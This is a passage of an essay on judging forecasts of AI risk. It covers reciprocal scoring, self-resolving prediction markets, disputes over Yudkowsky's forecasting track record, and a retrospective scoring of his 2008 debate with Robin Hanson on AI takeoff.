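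In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at only 15 percent. One cause is the temptation to ignore evidence that the other side may not have seen, and Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. Large teams don't help with evidence that everyone has seen and most people dismiss.

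The 2022 tournament reduced the pressure to conform by asking people for both their own forecast and a prediction of what others would say. For dates after 2030, the reciprocal score depended on the prediction of others' answers. People who predicted others well were less worried. Among AI specialists, the top fifth gave a median 0.24 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the specialists, though the top fifth was only five people.

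This favours the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting events. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting specialists' views. A specialist who wrongly thinks everybody shares her fears will score badly even if she is right that AI will kill everyone.

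In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still see great value in such methods, even if they improve forecasts only one to five years ahead. At that range, people can at least check periodically whether the crowd was right.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. When it closes, everyone except the last few forecasters receives a log score that uses the final forecast in place of the outcome, much as a judge's probability can settle a disputed bet.

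This gives Ann a reason to be honest. She expects the last forecaster to know everything she knows and more. If he is honest and reasons as she does, her best guess at his probability is her own current one. If she expected new evidence to raise her probability, she should have raised it already. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method therefore lets her use evidence that only she has, provided later forecasters can infer it from her forecast.

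*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that this is a way for people to predict their peers in sequence rather than a real market. It raises stronger doubts about an ordinary market that pays out on its own final price, because traders would be guessing only what other traders will pay. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications that way after long delays, but this is weak evidence that such markets work, because the traders had expected real results to decide the payouts.

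Neither method gives anyone new information about extinction. If every forecaster in the sequence holds the same mistaken worldview, the last one will too.

### Who can claim a track record?

Yudkowsky has made few scored forecasts, yet in spring 2022 he mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for being slow to anticipate AI progress. They had just brought forward their predicted date for an early form of general AI by several years, and he said he had not needed the latest news to expect that. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs forecasts that are published in advance, clearly worded, numerical, and numerous enough to rule out luck.

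Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, implying that it would move again, and it did within a month. One reader answered that if the forecast had not moved, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another said the forecast moved so much that almost anybody would have expected a five-year drop within three years, and gave another such drop an 80 percent chance. Yudkowsky could have gained at most 0.32 bit over that reader, by being certain of the drop. The forecast date later moved from 2036 to 2043 and then back to 2038.

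A better argument from his defenders was that he had warned about AI for decades, when hardly anyone took the danger seriously. One of them thought he deserved "a bajillion Bayes points". Scoring rules can miss this kind of insight. A reader imagined somebody in 1970 who said that future progress would come more from computers than from rockets. This was clearly right and very useful, but any precise question written in 1970 might have missed the point. Jotto999 suggested using a set of questions, such as how many people would own a computer and how many would fly in a rocket. That would have worked fairly well if someone had thought of it at the time.

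Recognizing a danger early can earn points in principle. Suppose that in 2005 Yudkowsky gave a 60 percent chance to AI becoming a leading public concern within twenty years, and most informed people would have given it 5 percent. He would now be 3.6 bits ahead of them. But nobody recorded either probability, and his admirers chose him after AI became important. If a dozen people had each championed a different neglected danger, and each danger had an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a leading concern, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one of those people seemed prescient today.

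Recognising that AI would matter is also different from knowing that it will kill everyone. Most of his credit is for the first claim, on which Christiano and many others now agree with him.

### Scoring Hanson against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky offered his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson as evidence of good judgement, saying later events had supported him more than Hanson. They had argued about whether a small group's AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. In the comments on the post, several people who knew the debate tried to score it.

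| Issue | Whose view looked better | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI would use a hand-built database before ordinary text | Yudkowsky's | Zack Davis |
| General methods or many specialised ones | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| How soon AI would matter | Yudkowsky's | Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Whether a small team could overtake the world | Hanson's | Christiano |
| How quickly AI would go from mediocre to excellent | Not Yudkowsky's | Christiano |

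The database was Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts written by people in a formal language. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to use random human writing. The success of language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text, seems to refute this. The example is about as good as retrospective evidence gets, because Hanson wrote down a fairly specific comparison in advance. Still, Davis chose it after seeing the models succeed, and stressed that this kind of exercise was too subjective to count as a forecasting record.

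Hanson gave no probability. If he meant 85 percent and Yudkowsky would have said 50, Yudkowsky gains 1.7 bits on the question of how machines acquire knowledge. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a machine will suddenly take over.

Christiano was harsher about Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability and extrapolated from their answers. One researcher reported 5 percent progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy, which implies 400 years in all. Christiano gave a 2022 language model ten letter puzzles of the kind used in that field, and it got nine right.

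The argument about small teams continued after the post. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where it appeared, thought OpenAI had employed only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, not so far from Yudkowsky's small group. Christiano answered that neither model was close to taking over the world, and that projects were getting bigger as they got closer to mattering. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had already moved away from it.

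Christiano thought Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson looked better overall, Kokotajlo said the verdict depended on how much weight each issue deserved, and Jotto999 would have called it ambiguous. Yudkowsky's successes suggest that he understood better than Hanson what sort of AI would work, which is a good reason to listen to him about AI. Hanson is ahead on the issue most closely related to catastrophe, the role of small teams, but a single small team with a large enough discovery would reverse that.
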